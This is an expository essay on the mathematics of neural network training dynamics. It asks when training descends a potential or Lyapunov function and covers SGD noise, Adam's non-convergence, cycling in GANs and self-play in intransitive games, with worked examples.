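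Suppose there are two training examples, with losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)². Their average is ½w² + ½, which is lowest at w = 0. A minibatch of one example gives a slope of −1 or +1 there, so with learning rate η the next step moves the weight to η or −η, and the average loss rises either way. If η is fixed, the weight never settles. At η = 0.1, its typical distance from zero is 0.23. No continuous function of w can fall at every step, because the function has a lowest value on the bounded range of weights, and the steps continue even from there.

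The probability of finding the weight at each place does settle. One can therefore treat the whole distribution of weights as the state and ask what function it descends. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles*, model training as continuous motion down the loss plus random jitter. The jitter's strength is set by a "temperature" T, equal to the learning rate divided by twice the batch size. They define a long-run potential as

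Φ(w) = −T log ρ(w),

where ρ is the distribution that training approaches. Φ is low where the weights spend most of their time. Chaudhari and Soatto prove that Φ equals the loss if and only if the jitter is equally strong in every direction and at every place. When it is uneven, the most likely weights need not lie at minima of the loss, and the motion can include a part that carries the weights around without lowering Φ.

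Noisy motion down a gradient can circulate. Take the loss ½(x² + 3y²) for two weights x and y, with noise that mostly pushes them up together or down together. The noise pushes the weights out along the diagonal. On the way back, y shrinks three times as fast as x, so the path bends towards the x axis. Because the weights return by a different route, there is a net clockwise current. If the noise is equally strong in x and y with a correlation of 0.8, the circulating part of the motion alone would carry the weights round an ellipse once every 6.5 units of time, even though the loss passes the symmetry test.

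Uneven noise does not always produce circulation, although Chaudhari and Soatto state that it does. If the loss is a round bowl and the noise in y is independent of the noise in x and twice as strong, Φ differs from the loss but nothing circulates. Near a minimum with constant noise, circulation requires the main axes of the noise to differ from those of the loss. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* reports that these axes often line up closely in large networks, which would weaken the circulation, although the approximation behind the reported alignment can be poor.

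The result also assumes that the continuous model is a good approximation to finite steps, that the long-run distribution exists and is unique, and that the circulating part flows like an incompressible fluid. Chaudhari and Soatto infer from the last assumption that the most likely paths are closed loops, but this doesn't follow when there are more than two weights. As in the larger harmonic games, the path may keep returning close to its starting point without ever reaching it.

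Their experiments used small image networks. The noise was uneven, with almost all of it in 0.3 to 2 per cent of the possible directions. They also trained a very small network for 100,000 epochs, or passes through the data, and found slow oscillations in the weights that random jitter alone would not produce. These oscillations suggest loops but don't show one directly, because slow drift across a flat region could leave a similar trace. They acknowledge that in practice people train deep networks for only a few epochs.

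Within the model, the relative entropy of the present distribution from the long-run one is certain to fall. But this holds for any random process that has a long-run distribution and whose next move depends only on its present state, including a noisy version of the rotation from the first section. A function of this kind therefore can't be used to distinguish a process that is heading somewhere from one that is going in circles.

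More recent work keeps the main idea. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) hypothesises that SGD with a fixed learning rate minimises the expected loss minus a temperature times the entropy, a measure of how widely the weights are spread. For a landscape with two valleys, *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) derives an effective loss in which uneven noise lowers the flatter valley and raises the sharper one. Circular currents also appear in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* describes them as persisting after the loss has levelled off. According to the review, most rigorous treatments still rely on the continuous approximation.

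### Training that destabilises at regular intervals

A more visible kind of repetition comes from two standard training techniques. *Batch normalisation* rescales the signals inside a network, so multiplying the affected weights by a positive constant leaves the output unchanged. *Weight decay* shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, which is equivalent to adding a multiple of |w|² to the loss.

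Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization and Weight Decay*, trained image networks with both techniques for up to 1,000 epochs. The loss repeatedly fell almost to zero and then shot up.

The mechanism depends on the length of the weight vector. Since rescaling the weights doesn't change the output, the gradient of the original loss is at right angles to the weights, and a step in that direction makes the vector longer. When the loss is high, these steps are large and the weights grow. When the loss is nearly zero, weight decay dominates and the weights shrink. But halving the weights quadruples the curvature of the loss. Eventually the steps are too large for the curvature, the weights jump out of the low-loss region, and the large gradients outside it make them grow again.

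This happens with full-batch gradient descent too, so sampling noise isn't the cause. When Lobacheva and colleagues fixed the length of the weights from epoch 150, a run that had destabilised at epoch 200 no longer did so. When they fixed it from epoch 180, the loss rose only once.

In actual training, the combined loss repeatedly rises because the weights move in steps of finite size. In continuous time, motion at right angles to the weights doesn't lengthen them, so weight decay would shrink them steadily and the combined loss would fall forever. The combined loss is therefore an exact potential function for the continuous-time flow.

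The loss and the length of the weights repeat, but the weights themselves don't complete a cycle. Lobacheva and colleagues compared the low points of different periods and found that the weights moved further from the earlier solution each time. For one dataset, later solutions soon differed from it about as much as independently trained networks would. The full state is like the corkscrew, which looks like a circle when we plot only two of its three coordinates.

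Most engineers never see this behaviour, because they train for fewer epochs and reduce the learning rate along the way. For similar networks, *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, the long-run distribution minimises a function that combines the expected loss, the entropy and the squared length of the weights. The theorem assumes that this length has settled, so it doesn't cover training in which the length keeps rising and falling.

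### Adam

Adam is a popular variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. It keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves each weight by −αm/√v, where α is a base step size. Two settings between 0 and 1, β₁ and β₂, determine how slowly the influence of old gradients on m and v decays.

*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) shows that Adam can systematically move in the wrong direction. Suppose w is a number between −1 and 1, and the slope of the loss is C on every third step and −1 on the other two. If C is more than 2, the average slope is positive and the best choice is w = −1. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²), Adam goes to w = 1, the worst point in the range.

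With C = 3, so that β₂ = 0.1, three successive moves are about −1.05α, +0.76α and +0.97α. The large slope increases v immediately, so Adam divides the one helpful step by almost 3, but its effect on v has mostly decayed by the time the two small slopes come. The net movement is +0.68α, whereas plain gradient descent with step size α would have moved by −α.

In this example the loss changes from step to step, but *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) restates it as a single fixed loss, the sum of several examples' losses. Adam therefore climbs the loss it is meant to descend. Because w lies on a line, its average motion still descends a function, −w, but this function ranks the possible weights in the opposite order to the loss.

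Reddi and colleagues extended the result to every choice with β₁ less than √β₂, which includes the usual 0.9 and 0.999, and proposed a variant of Adam that keeps the largest v so far. But they choose the problem after the settings, and as the 2022 paper points out, different settings need different counterexamples. The result therefore doesn't show that a given pair of settings fails on every problem. If β₂ is close to 1 in the example above, v hardly changes between steps and Adam moves downhill on average.

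| Work on Adam | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) | Any β₁ and β₂, with the problem chosen afterwards | Some problem, with slopes of size 1 to 3, defeats Adam |
| *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) | Minibatches | Adam converges or diverges depending on β₁ and β₂, and in general may only get near a point of zero slope |
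| *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (2024) | Minibatches | Adam follows its own field of arrows, and typically stops where the loss still slopes |
| *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods* (2024) | Minibatches, learning rate kept above some positive value | Adam settles at no point |
| *Modeling AdaGrad, RMSProp, and Adam with Integro-Differential Equations* (2024) | Continuous time, exact gradient | A Lyapunov function exists, and the weights approach points of zero slope |

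The last row shows the same pattern for momentum, where a suitable function still decreases in continuous time without noise. The problem in the other rows comes from dividing noisy gradients by a quantity that varies with the same noise.

### Changing the data during training

All of this assumes that the loss stays the same. If the engineer changes the mix of training examples, the loss depends on time as well as on the weights, and under gradient flow

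dL/dt = −|∇L|² + ∂L/∂t.

The last term is how much the loss would change if the weights were held fixed, and it can be positive or negative. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) accordingly treats gradient flow of a time-independent function "without external driving" as an idealised regime.

Changing the loss once, as when an engineer trains a network on general text and then on medical text, replaces one potential function with another. The weights then descend the new loss and may climb the old one. Repeated changes can produce a cycle. Suppose the loss switches between ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)² after every unit of time. The weight settles into a cycle between −0.46 and 0.46. The current loss falls from 1.07 to 0.14 between switches and jumps back to 1.07 at each switch. If the state includes the position in the schedule, it returns exactly to earlier values, so no strict Lyapunov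 function exists.

If the loss switches every tenth of a unit, the weight stays within 0.05 of zero, which minimizes the average of the two losses. Rapid changes therefore act like minibatches, and the average loss is a good guide to where the weights will go. Slow changes act like the weather in Friedman and colleagues' lizard model, where the population moves toward one endpoint and then another. In both cases the schedule is fixed in advance. The behavior is different when the changes depend on the weights, which can happen when a second network has its own loss or when a model's outputs determine its rewards.

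### The exact statement and the approximate one

When a network is trained by gradient flow on a fixed, smooth loss, with the gradient computed from all the data, the loss is exactly a potential function. Only weaker statements hold for other versions of training.

| Training on a fixed loss | What falls | How far the statement holds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | The loss | Exact, and the loss is a potential function |
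| Full-batch steps with curvature below 2/η | The loss, at every step | Exact, but only as a Lyapunov function |
| Full-batch steps at the edge of stability | The loss at the averaged weights | Approximate, supported by experiments |
| Momentum in continuous time | The loss plus kinetic energy | Exact, as a weak Lyapunov function |
| SGD in the continuous model | Relative entropy from the long-run distribution | Exact in the model, which approximates training |
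| Adam with minibatches | No known function in general | The loss may even rise to its maximum |

The usual claim about training in practice is that the loss falls on average over long periods if engineers choose the settings well. They check for this trend by watching the loss. The claim doesn't follow from the fact that the gradient is conservative.

This weakens the contrast that Fowler's argument suggests. Selection with fixed fitnesses also has an exact potential function under the Shahshahani metric, but loses it when fitness depends on frequency or when there is recombination. Gradient descent can cycle on a loss as simple as ½λw² if the steps are too large. A fair comparison would be between idealised training and idealised selection, or between real training and real evolution. In each case, either both processes have a function to climb or descend, or neither does.

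## Adversarial training: two networks with opposed losses

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The *generator* turns random numbers into samples, such as images. The *discriminator* takes a sample, either from the training data or from the generator, and scores how likely it is to have been generated. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate the two sources better and the generator to produce samples that the discriminator misclassifies. *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) describes the hope that the pair reaches an equilibrium at which generated samples are indistinguishable from real ones.

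In the simplest version, which *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes, the two losses always add up to zero. A single function L(θ, ψ) of both networks' weights then defines the whole game. The generator's weights θ move to lower it, and the discriminator's weights ψ move to raise it:

dθ/dt = −∂L/∂θ and dψ/dt = ∂L/∂ψ.

The state consists of both lists of weights. Each network's weights move in the direction that would reduce its own loss fastest if the other network's weights stayed fixed. L changes at the rate −|∂L/∂θ|² + |∂L/∂ψ|², which can be positive or negative.

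A process made of two descents can be much less orderly than a single descent. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, cites a proof that any continuous dynamics can arise from players that each descend their own loss, where a player is any set of weights that has one. If each player controls one coordinate, it moves along a line while the others stay fixed, and every continuous flow on a line descends some function, as with two competing types. Knowing that each part of a system descends its own loss therefore doesn't restrict what the whole system can do.

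### The smallest case

Suppose one player controls x and lowers xy, while the other controls y and raises xy. The slope of xy in the x direction is y, and in the y direction it is x, so

dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x.

This is the rotation from the first section, so the pair circles the origin at a constant distance. At (1, 0), the second player gains by raising y. Once y is positive, the first player gains by lowering x. Since x is falling fastest at (0, 1), it continues into negative values, and the second player then gains by lowering y. On each trip around the circle, the product xy rises to ½ twice and falls to −½ twice.

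In practice both players take finite steps. If they move at the same time with step size η, then x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx, which multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5 per cent a step, or roughly 145-fold in 1,000 steps. Smaller steps slow the growth but do not stop it. Covering the same 100 units of time with η = 0.01 takes 10,000 steps, and the distance still grows by 65 per cent.

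The stepwise version therefore never returns to an earlier state, and the negative of the squared distance from the origin is a strict Lyapunov function for it. This function falls because the pair moves away from the origin, the only point where neither player could do better by moving alone. If the players take turns instead, so that the second responds to the new value of x, the pair no longer spirals outward. With η = 0.1, it stays on an ellipse where x² + y² − 0.1xy is constant.

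### Splitting the Jacobian

In *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) and its longer successor, *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019), the starting point is that the players' slopes, listed together, need not be the gradient of any one function. The symmetry test detects this, and both papers go further by splitting the Jacobian J into two parts. If Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged, then

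J = S + A, where S = ½(J + Jᵀ) and A = ½(J − Jᵀ).

S is symmetric, and A is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. For the spiral in the first section, S is the Jacobian of the sink and A is the Jacobian of the rotation.

If A is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game, and the players' separate descents together amount to gradient descent on one shared function. If S is zero everywhere, Letcher and colleagues call the game *Hamiltonian*, after the equations for frictionless motion. Half the squared length of the list of slopes then stays constant. In the xy game this quantity is ½(x² + y²), so the pair can't approach the origin.

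Opposed losses do not by themselves make a game Hamiltonian; it also depends on how each player's slope changes when the other moves. Suppose one player lowers x² + y² by changing x and the other raises it by changing y. The losses are exact opposites, but neither player's slope depends on the other's position, so the game has the potential function x² − y² and never cycles.

Letcher and colleagues also show how rotation interferes with descent. They give one player the loss ½x² + 10xy and the other ½y² − 10xy. In continuous time, the squared distance from the origin falls everywhere. But a step of size η multiplies it by (1 − η)² + 100η², so the distance shrinks only if η is below about 0.02. Without the xy terms, it would shrink for any step size below 2. In their experiment, training converged extremely slowly at η = 0.01 and diverged at 0.032 and 0.1. According to the formula, the distance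 changes by −0.5, +2 and +35 per cent per step at these three step sizes.

The split applies to the Jacobian, the table of slopes, at each state. Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* that it does not in general divide a game into a potential game and a Hamiltonian game. The two-weight case shows why. In a Hamiltonian game both diagonal entries of the Jacobian are zero, so the speed of x depends only on y and the speed of y depends only on x. The off-diagonal entries must be equal and opposite everywhere, but one can vary only with y and the other only with x, so both must be constant. A Hamiltonian game with two weights therefore has the same curl at every state. Adding a potential game doesn't change the curl, so a game whose curl varies between states is not a sum of the two.

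Finite games, by contrast, always divide into a potential part and a harmonic part. For games played with weights, Zhou and colleagues offer two substitutes for this division. Both split the game into a potential part and an incompressible part, whose flow neither expands nor contracts. In the first, the potential part is exact and the incompressible part is only approximate, and the second reverses this. If the paths of the incompressible part stay within a bounded region, the motion is Poincaré recurrent, as in harmonic games.

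### A GAN with one weight on each side

In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) reduced a GAN to one weight per network. Every real data point is 0, the generator always outputs θ, and the discriminator gives an input x the score ψx. Training should therefore bring θ to 0. Apart from a constant, the shared function is f(ψθ), usually with f(t) = −log(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

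The weights circle the rest point at θ = ψ = 0, with θ² + ψ² constant. When θ is positive, the discriminator's slope ψ rises, which pushes θ down towards 0. ψ is at its highest when θ reaches 0, so the generator overshoots. At that moment the generator's output matches the data exactly, so the discriminator's gradient is zero and its slope does not flatten. This GAN also cannot be split into a potential game and a Hamiltonian game. Its curl is 1 at the rest point and about 0.14 at θ = ψ = 1.

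The weights move outwards at every learning rate when the two networks update simultaneously, but Mescheder and colleagues observed stable oscillations when the updates alternated. They also tested several proposed modifications. A *Wasserstein GAN* limits how steep the discriminator can be, while its variant WGAN-GP instead uses a penalty that pulls the slope towards a nonzero value. Neither reliably settles when the discriminator gets a fixed number of updates per generator update. Adding random noise to the data makes training settle, as does penalising any nonzero slope in the discriminator.

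| Training of the one-weight GAN | What happens near the rest point |
|---|---|
| Continuous time, no modification | Circles |
| Simultaneous steps | Moves outwards |
| Alternating steps | Oscillates without settling |
| Wasserstein GAN or WGAN-GP, fixed number of discriminator updates | Does not generally settle |
| Noise added to the data | Settles if the steps are small |
| Penalty on any slope of the discriminator | Settles if the steps are small |

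The penalty ½γψ² works because it adds −γψ to the rate of change of ψ, so the squared distance θ² + ψ² changes at the rate −2γψ². Like the loss plus kinetic energy in training with momentum, this squared distance is only a weak Lyapunov function, but it still rules out cycles. With the usual f, a γ of 1 or more also removes the turning near the rest point. The engineer wants the generator to output 0 with or without the penalty, so the purpose of the training does not determine whether the weights cycle.

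How far this carries over to real GANs depends on the data. Earlier work proved that unmodified GANs converge near an equilibrium if the real and generated data both spread over a full region of the space of possible inputs. Images probably don't, because almost all combinations of pixels look like noise. Mescheder and colleagues proved that their penalty makes larger GANs converge even when the data are confined to a thin surface. The proof assumes that the weights start close enough to an equilibrium and that the generator can reproduce the data exactly. In their experiments, the penalty gave stable training on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on faces of 1024 by 1024 pixels, where unmodified training soon produced only a narrow range of images. They also note that WGAN-GP has worked well in practice, although it fails on their example.

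### Updates that anticipate the turn

Engineers can also leave the losses alone and change the update rule. The *optimistic* rule that Daskalakis and colleagues propose replaces the current slope with twice the current slope minus the previous one. If the slope has been changing steadily, this extrapolation estimates the next slope, so each player responds to where the other is about to be. In the xy game the rule is

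xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 2ηyₜ + ηyₜ₋₁ and yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + 2ηxₜ − ηxₜ₋₁.

With η = 0.1, the distance from the origin soon shrinks by about 0.5 per cent a step, and after 1,000 steps it is less than 1 per cent of its starting value. The state must now include the previous positions as well as the current ones, and this larger state has a strict Lyapunov function. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the rule converges in all games of this type, in which the shared function is linear in each player's weights. *Interaction Matters* (2018) proved that convergence is exponentially fast when every direction in one player's weights interacts with some direction in the other's.

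An *extra-gradient* step takes a trial step, then moves from the original position using the slopes at the trial point. In the xy game this multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, so the distance shrinks at every step if η is below 1. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) proves that the method converges in a wider class of "coherent" problems, roughly those where the ordinary updates never point away from a solution.

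Letcher and colleagues propose a correction called *symplectic gradient adjustment*, which uses the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian to add a sideways push to each update. In the xy game, this push points straight at the origin, and at full strength it turns the rotation into the spiral from the first section. When the players share a single loss, the antisymmetric part is zero and the adjustment does nothing. An older method, consensus optimisation, uses the whole Jacobian. It also works on the xy game, but it can drive players who share a single loss to the maximum of that loss.

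The experiments are encouraging but small. Daskalakis and colleagues trained a generator to learn the mean of a distribution centred at (3, 4). Ordinary training circled this point, while optimistic training converged to it. The average position over the ordinary loop was also (3, 4), but averaging is not reliable for deep networks because it is guaranteed to work only for losses with a much simpler shape. Optimistic methods also scored better than ordinary ones on DNA sequences and small photographs, but this does not prove that cycling caused the difference. Letcher and colleagues trained a GAN on points from 16 clusters. With ordinary training, the generator covered only some clusters and later switched between them, while with adjusted training it learned all 16.

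These corrections can make a player's own loss rise. Letcher and colleagues accept this because they want the pair to reach a stable point, and they describe the players as "but a means to an end". Corrected training therefore lowers a function that is neither player's loss.

### Solving one side exactly

A scalar function also exists if the discriminator reaches its best response before every generator update. The generator then faces the worst-case loss

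W(θ) = max L(θ, ψ), where the maximum is over ψ.

W depends only on θ. At the discriminator's optimum, a small change in ψ has no first-order effect on L, so the slope of W equals the slope of L in θ with ψ held at its best value. The ordinary generator update is therefore gradient descent on W wherever W is smooth.

For example, let L = xy − ½y², where one player lowers L through x and the other raises it through y. The best y is x, and W is ½x². If y always equals x, then dx/dt = −x and W falls to zero. If y instead moves at its ordinary speed, dy/dt = x − y, then W changes at the rate −xy, which is positive whenever x and y have opposite signs. The pair still spirals in to the origin, but W sometimes rises on the way. W is therefore a potential function for the process only if the inner player keeps y at its best value.

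For the original GAN, W is essentially the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the real and generated distributions differ. *Generalized Dual Discriminator GANs* (2025) extends this kind of result to a GAN with two discriminators, where the generator minimises a fixed combination of two divergences once both discriminators are optimal. In practice engineers rarely train the discriminator that far. Daskalakis and colleagues explain that in the original GAN a very powerful discriminator leaves the generator with slopes close to zero, so it can hardly learn. A Wasserstein GAN avoids this problem, and Mescheder and colleagues note that it would converge with a fully trained discriminator. In the one-weight example W is then proportional to |θ|, but the best discriminator slope jumps from one extreme to the other as θ crosses zero, and a few small updates can't follow that jump.

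Engineers also use the term "adversarial training" for making a classifier robust to slightly altered inputs. For each training example, they search for the alteration that raises the loss most, within a limit such as a maximum change to any pixel. They then update the weights to lower the loss on the altered example. The function to minimise is

R(w) = the average over examples of max loss(w, input + δ),

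where the maximum is over the permitted alterations δ. The search starts afresh for every update, so the adversary has no weights of its own that carry over, and the state is just w. If the search always finds the worst alteration, R is one fixed function and everything in the previous section about single-loss training applies. If it stops at a weaker alteration, the update lowers the loss there and may still raise R.

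### Why no update rule works for every game

Letcher proved that no "reasonable" update rule can restore a falling function in every game. A reasonable rule stops only where every player's slope is zero, and it avoids strict maxima, where every player can lower its loss by moving in any direction.

One of his examples is a game with two weights in which the first player lowers, and the second raises,

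L = xy − ½x² + ½y² + ¼x⁴ − ¼y⁴.

Under ordinary descent in continuous time, dx/dt = −y + x − x³ and dy/dt = x + y − y³, so x² + y² changes at the rate 2(x² + y² − x⁴ − y⁴). Away from the origin, this rate is positive at distances below 1 and negative at distances above √2, so the pair ends up in the ring between them unless it starts at the origin. The origin is the only rest point and lies outside the ring, so by the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem the path approaches a closed loop. Letcher proved that optimistic updates, extra-gradient steps, symplectic adjustment and several other methods also stay bounded without converging in this game, from almost every start, if their steps are small enough.

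If a reasonable rule keeps the weights within a bounded region, no continuous function of the weights that is bounded below can fall at every update except at rest points. The weights must come close to some state again and again. If such a function existed, it could not fall any further from that state, so that state would have to be a rest point. A reasonable rule has only one possible rest point here, the origin, so the weights would converge to it. But the origin is a strict maximum, which a reasonable rule avoids.

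Letcher constructed a pair of losses that both grow without limit in every direction but whose only shared rest point is a strict maximum. This can't happen with a single continuous loss, because one that grows without limit in every direction always has a lowest point. In 1,000 runs on Letcher's game with a learning rate of 0.01, every method he tested cycled without settling. He also proved that even when a game has a minimum, the region from which training reaches it can be so small that a random start almost always misses it.

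Letcher leaves open whether large GANs behave like these constructed games. The minima of large GANs may attract training from wide regions, and the success of slope penalties on images suggests that at least some do. Engineers also do not always want training to converge. Letcher and colleagues mention "intrinsic curiosity" systems, in which two opposed losses keep an agent searching for new experiences. Such an agent would stop exploring if its training settled at a fixed point.

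## Self-play and populations of game-playing agents

In self-play, a system learns a game such as chess by playing against present or past copies of itself. One network therefore plays both sides, whereas a GAN's generator and discriminator have different jobs. TD-Gammon learned backgammon through self-play in the 1990s, and AlphaZero later learned chess, shogi and Go.

In self-play, the rule for winning stays fixed, as the loss does in single-loss training, but the opponent changes with every update. Training also can't be raising the system's score in its own games, because a player at any skill level breaks even on average against an exact copy of itself.

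### The AlphaZero objection

This is why Byrnes chose AlphaZero for his reply to *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*. AlphaZero's best behaviour changes as its opponent changes. One could say that its objective is always checkmate, whatever behaviour leads there, but one could equally say that evolution's objective is always inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies of an organism's genes spread through its relatives as well as its own offspring. Byrnes granted that AlphaZero reached very strong play instead of cycling, but he thought nothing in the set-up guaranteed this.

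Fowler conceded most of the point. He wrote that AlphaZero's training "should fit under any reasonable definition of optimisation", and he saw no fundamental reason why similar training on a variant game couldn't get stuck in a loop. He thereby gave up the inference that a process that loops has no goal, since he accepted that a clear optimiser might loop.

The one distinction he could still think of was that AlphaZero contains an explicit rule for checkmate, a set of conditions on the board that a programmer can point to and change. The nearest equivalent for evolution would be changing the environment so that different organisms evolve, but the environment contains no explicit definition of fitness.

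Byrnes doubted that explicitness matters. His example was a single line of code that estimates 1/√x by repeatedly replacing y with y(1.5 − xy²/2). If x = 4 and y starts at 0.3, y becomes 0.396, then 0.470, then 0.497, approaching 1/√4 = 0.5. The code keeps improving the estimate without ever calculating its error.

A further problem with relying on the rule for checkmate is that it determines who won a game but doesn't rank the players. The rule that rock beats scissors is just as explicit and as easy for a programmer to change, but it doesn't rank rock, paper and scissors. Whether self-play climbs a potential function therefore depends on the pattern of results among different players.

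### When beating the last version is enough

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes a game by a function φ(v, w) of two players' weights. Here, we take φ to be v's margin over w, the share of games v wins minus the share it loses, so φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w). In each round of self-play, a learning algorithm searches for a new player with a positive margin over the current one. The method assumes that a player that beats the latest version will also beat all earlier ones.

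That assumption holds if every player v has a rating f(v) and the higher-rated player always has the advantage. The Elo system used in chess, for example, gives the probability that v beats w as σ(f(v) − f(w)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

Under Elo's model, training against a fixed opponent soon stops working. On the usual chess scale, a player 800 points ahead wins 99 per cent of games, and a small gain in rating then raises the win probability only about 1/25 as much as it would against an equal opponent. Self-play avoids this because the opponent improves too.

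Self-play also has a potential function when v beats w with probability σ(f(v) − f(w)), where f is a player's rating. The gradient of this probability with respect to v's weights is σ′(f(v) − f(w)) times the gradient of f. In self-play the two ratings are always equal, so the first factor is constant. If the weights follow this gradient continuously, they move by steepest ascent on f, and the potential function is −f, up to a constant factor. Although the opponent changes at every step, as Byrnes said, every opponent gives the same direction of improvement.

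The *disc game* behaves very differently. Each player is a point in a disc, and the margin is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

With w held fixed, the slope in v is (w₂, −w₁). In self-play w equals v, so the flow is (v₂, −v₁), which is the clockwise version of the rotation in the first section. With steps of size 0.1 and enough room in the disc, each new version beats the 31 versions before it and loses to the 32 before those. An engineer who tested each version only against recent ones would see uninterrupted progress.

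### Splitting a table of results

Most games lie somewhere between these two. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any such φ is the sum of the differences between players' ratings and a cyclic part. A player's rating is its average margin over all players in the pool, including a zero for playing itself. In the cyclic part, every player's average is zero. This is the same division into a potential part and a harmonic part that Candogan and colleagues found for finite games.

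Suppose A beats B by 0.6, meaning that it wins 80 per cent of their games and loses 20 per cent. B beats C by 0.6, and A and C are even. A's rating is (0 + 0.6 + 0)/3 = 0.2, B's is 0 and C's is −0.2.

| Pair | Margin | Explained by ratings | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B against C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C against A | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sum of squares | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

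The last column is a game of rock-paper-scissors with a margin of 0.4 and accounts for two thirds of the squared total. Ratings predict that A beats C comfortably, but the cyclic part cancels that advantage exactly.

Yet self-play among these three players wouldn't cycle. Starting from C, it would move to B, then to A, and stop there because nobody beats A. Now suppose B beats A by 0.1, C beats B by 0.1 and A beats C by 0.7. The ratings are again 0.2, 0 and −0.2, and the cyclic part is only 53 per cent of the squared total. But self-play now cycles forever from A to B to C and back to A, and the first two moves lower the rating. So the relative size of the cyclic part doesn't determine whether a learner cycles, just as the size of the potential part didn't determine which way the rock-paper-scissors population spiralled.

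The split also depends on which agents are in the pool. In rock-paper-scissors with a margin of 1, all three ratings are zero. Adding a second copy of scissors raises rock's rating to 0.25 and lowers paper's to −0.25, although it adds no new way of playing. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore prefer to study the set of all mixtures of the table's rows, which stays the same when an agent is duplicated.

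The size of the cyclic part also depends on the scale used for φ. If A, B and C follow Elo's model exactly, and A beats B and B beats C by a margin of 0.6 each, then A beats C by 0.88. The split then gives a cyclic part of about 2 per cent, even though one list of ratings predicts every margin. The cyclic part disappears if φ is the logarithm of the odds of winning, a version that Balduzzi and colleagues also offer.

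### Training against a population

An engineer can restore a fixed target by freezing a pool of opponents. The average margin against that pool is a single function of the learner's weights, so training against the pool is training on a single loss. A rating is the same kind of function, with the whole space of players as the pool. With a smaller pool, the learner may become very good at beating its members but still play badly against everyone else.

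Population methods instead keep adding players to the pool. In *fictitious play*, each new player trains against an even mixture of all the previous ones. Another method trains each new player against the pool's *Nash mixture*, the mixture that no player in the pool beats. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a third, in which each player in the Nash mixture trains only against the players it already beats or ties with. In rock-paper-scissors, this makes rock beat scissors more decisively, whereas training rock against paper would make it more like scissors, and the three players would become more alike. They acknowledge that their method can also produce specialists, each with one trick that works on one opponent.

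Balduzzi and colleagues tested the methods on two highly intransitive games of dividing up resources. In Colonel Blotto, each player spreads 10 coins over three areas, and whoever has more coins in an area wins it. The other game was a smooth variant of Blotto that allows training by gradients. Their own method won for most computing budgets, and self-play came last. But self-play's output was only its final player. When they kept every player that self-play had produced, the gap narrowed in the smooth game, and in Blotto self-play slightly outperformed the first two population methods, so at least in that game it had been producing useful players and discarding them.

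One way to compare two populations is to let each side choose its best mixture of players and measure the resulting margin. Adding a player can't lower a population's result against any given rival population, because the old mixtures are still available. So if no players are discarded, this measure never falls. That makes it a weak Lyapunov function (with the sign reversed), but the guarantee means little, since it would hold even if the new players were random.

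A more demanding measure is distance from equilibrium, the margin by which the best possible opponent would beat the player. In a disc of radius R, that margin is R times the player's distance from the centre. As in the xy game of the previous section, this distance stays constant in continuous time and grows with finite steps. Here it grows until the player reaches the rim, so up to that point each version is easier to exploit than its predecessor, even though it beats that predecessor.

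| Training | What moves in one direction | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Against a frozen pool, in small exact steps | Average margin over the pool | Results against anyone outside it |
| Self-play under Elo's model | The rating | Whether a real game fits the model |
| Continuous self-play in the disc game | Nothing strictly, since distance from equilibrium stays constant | |
| A pool that only grows | The best mixture's result against any rival, which never falls | Whether the new players add anything |

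### Spinning tops

If self-play fails in intransitive games, its success at chess and Go needs explaining. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the variety of styles that counter one another. There are few styles at the lowest skill levels, because losing to everyone also takes some skill. At middle levels, enormous numbers of styles beat one another in cycles, and these cycles shrink at higher levels.

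Czarnecki and colleagues proved that the middle of the shape is wide. Two players can use their opening moves to signal a number to each other, then win or lose on purpose according to an agreed table. If each can send n bits before the result is decided, then for any pattern of wins, draws and losses, some set of about 2ⁿ strategies produces it. For noughts and crosses n is 5.58, enough for 47 strategies. For Go it is at least 1,000, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. They note that people are unlikely ever to play these strategies, so the theorem doesn't establish the rest of the shape.

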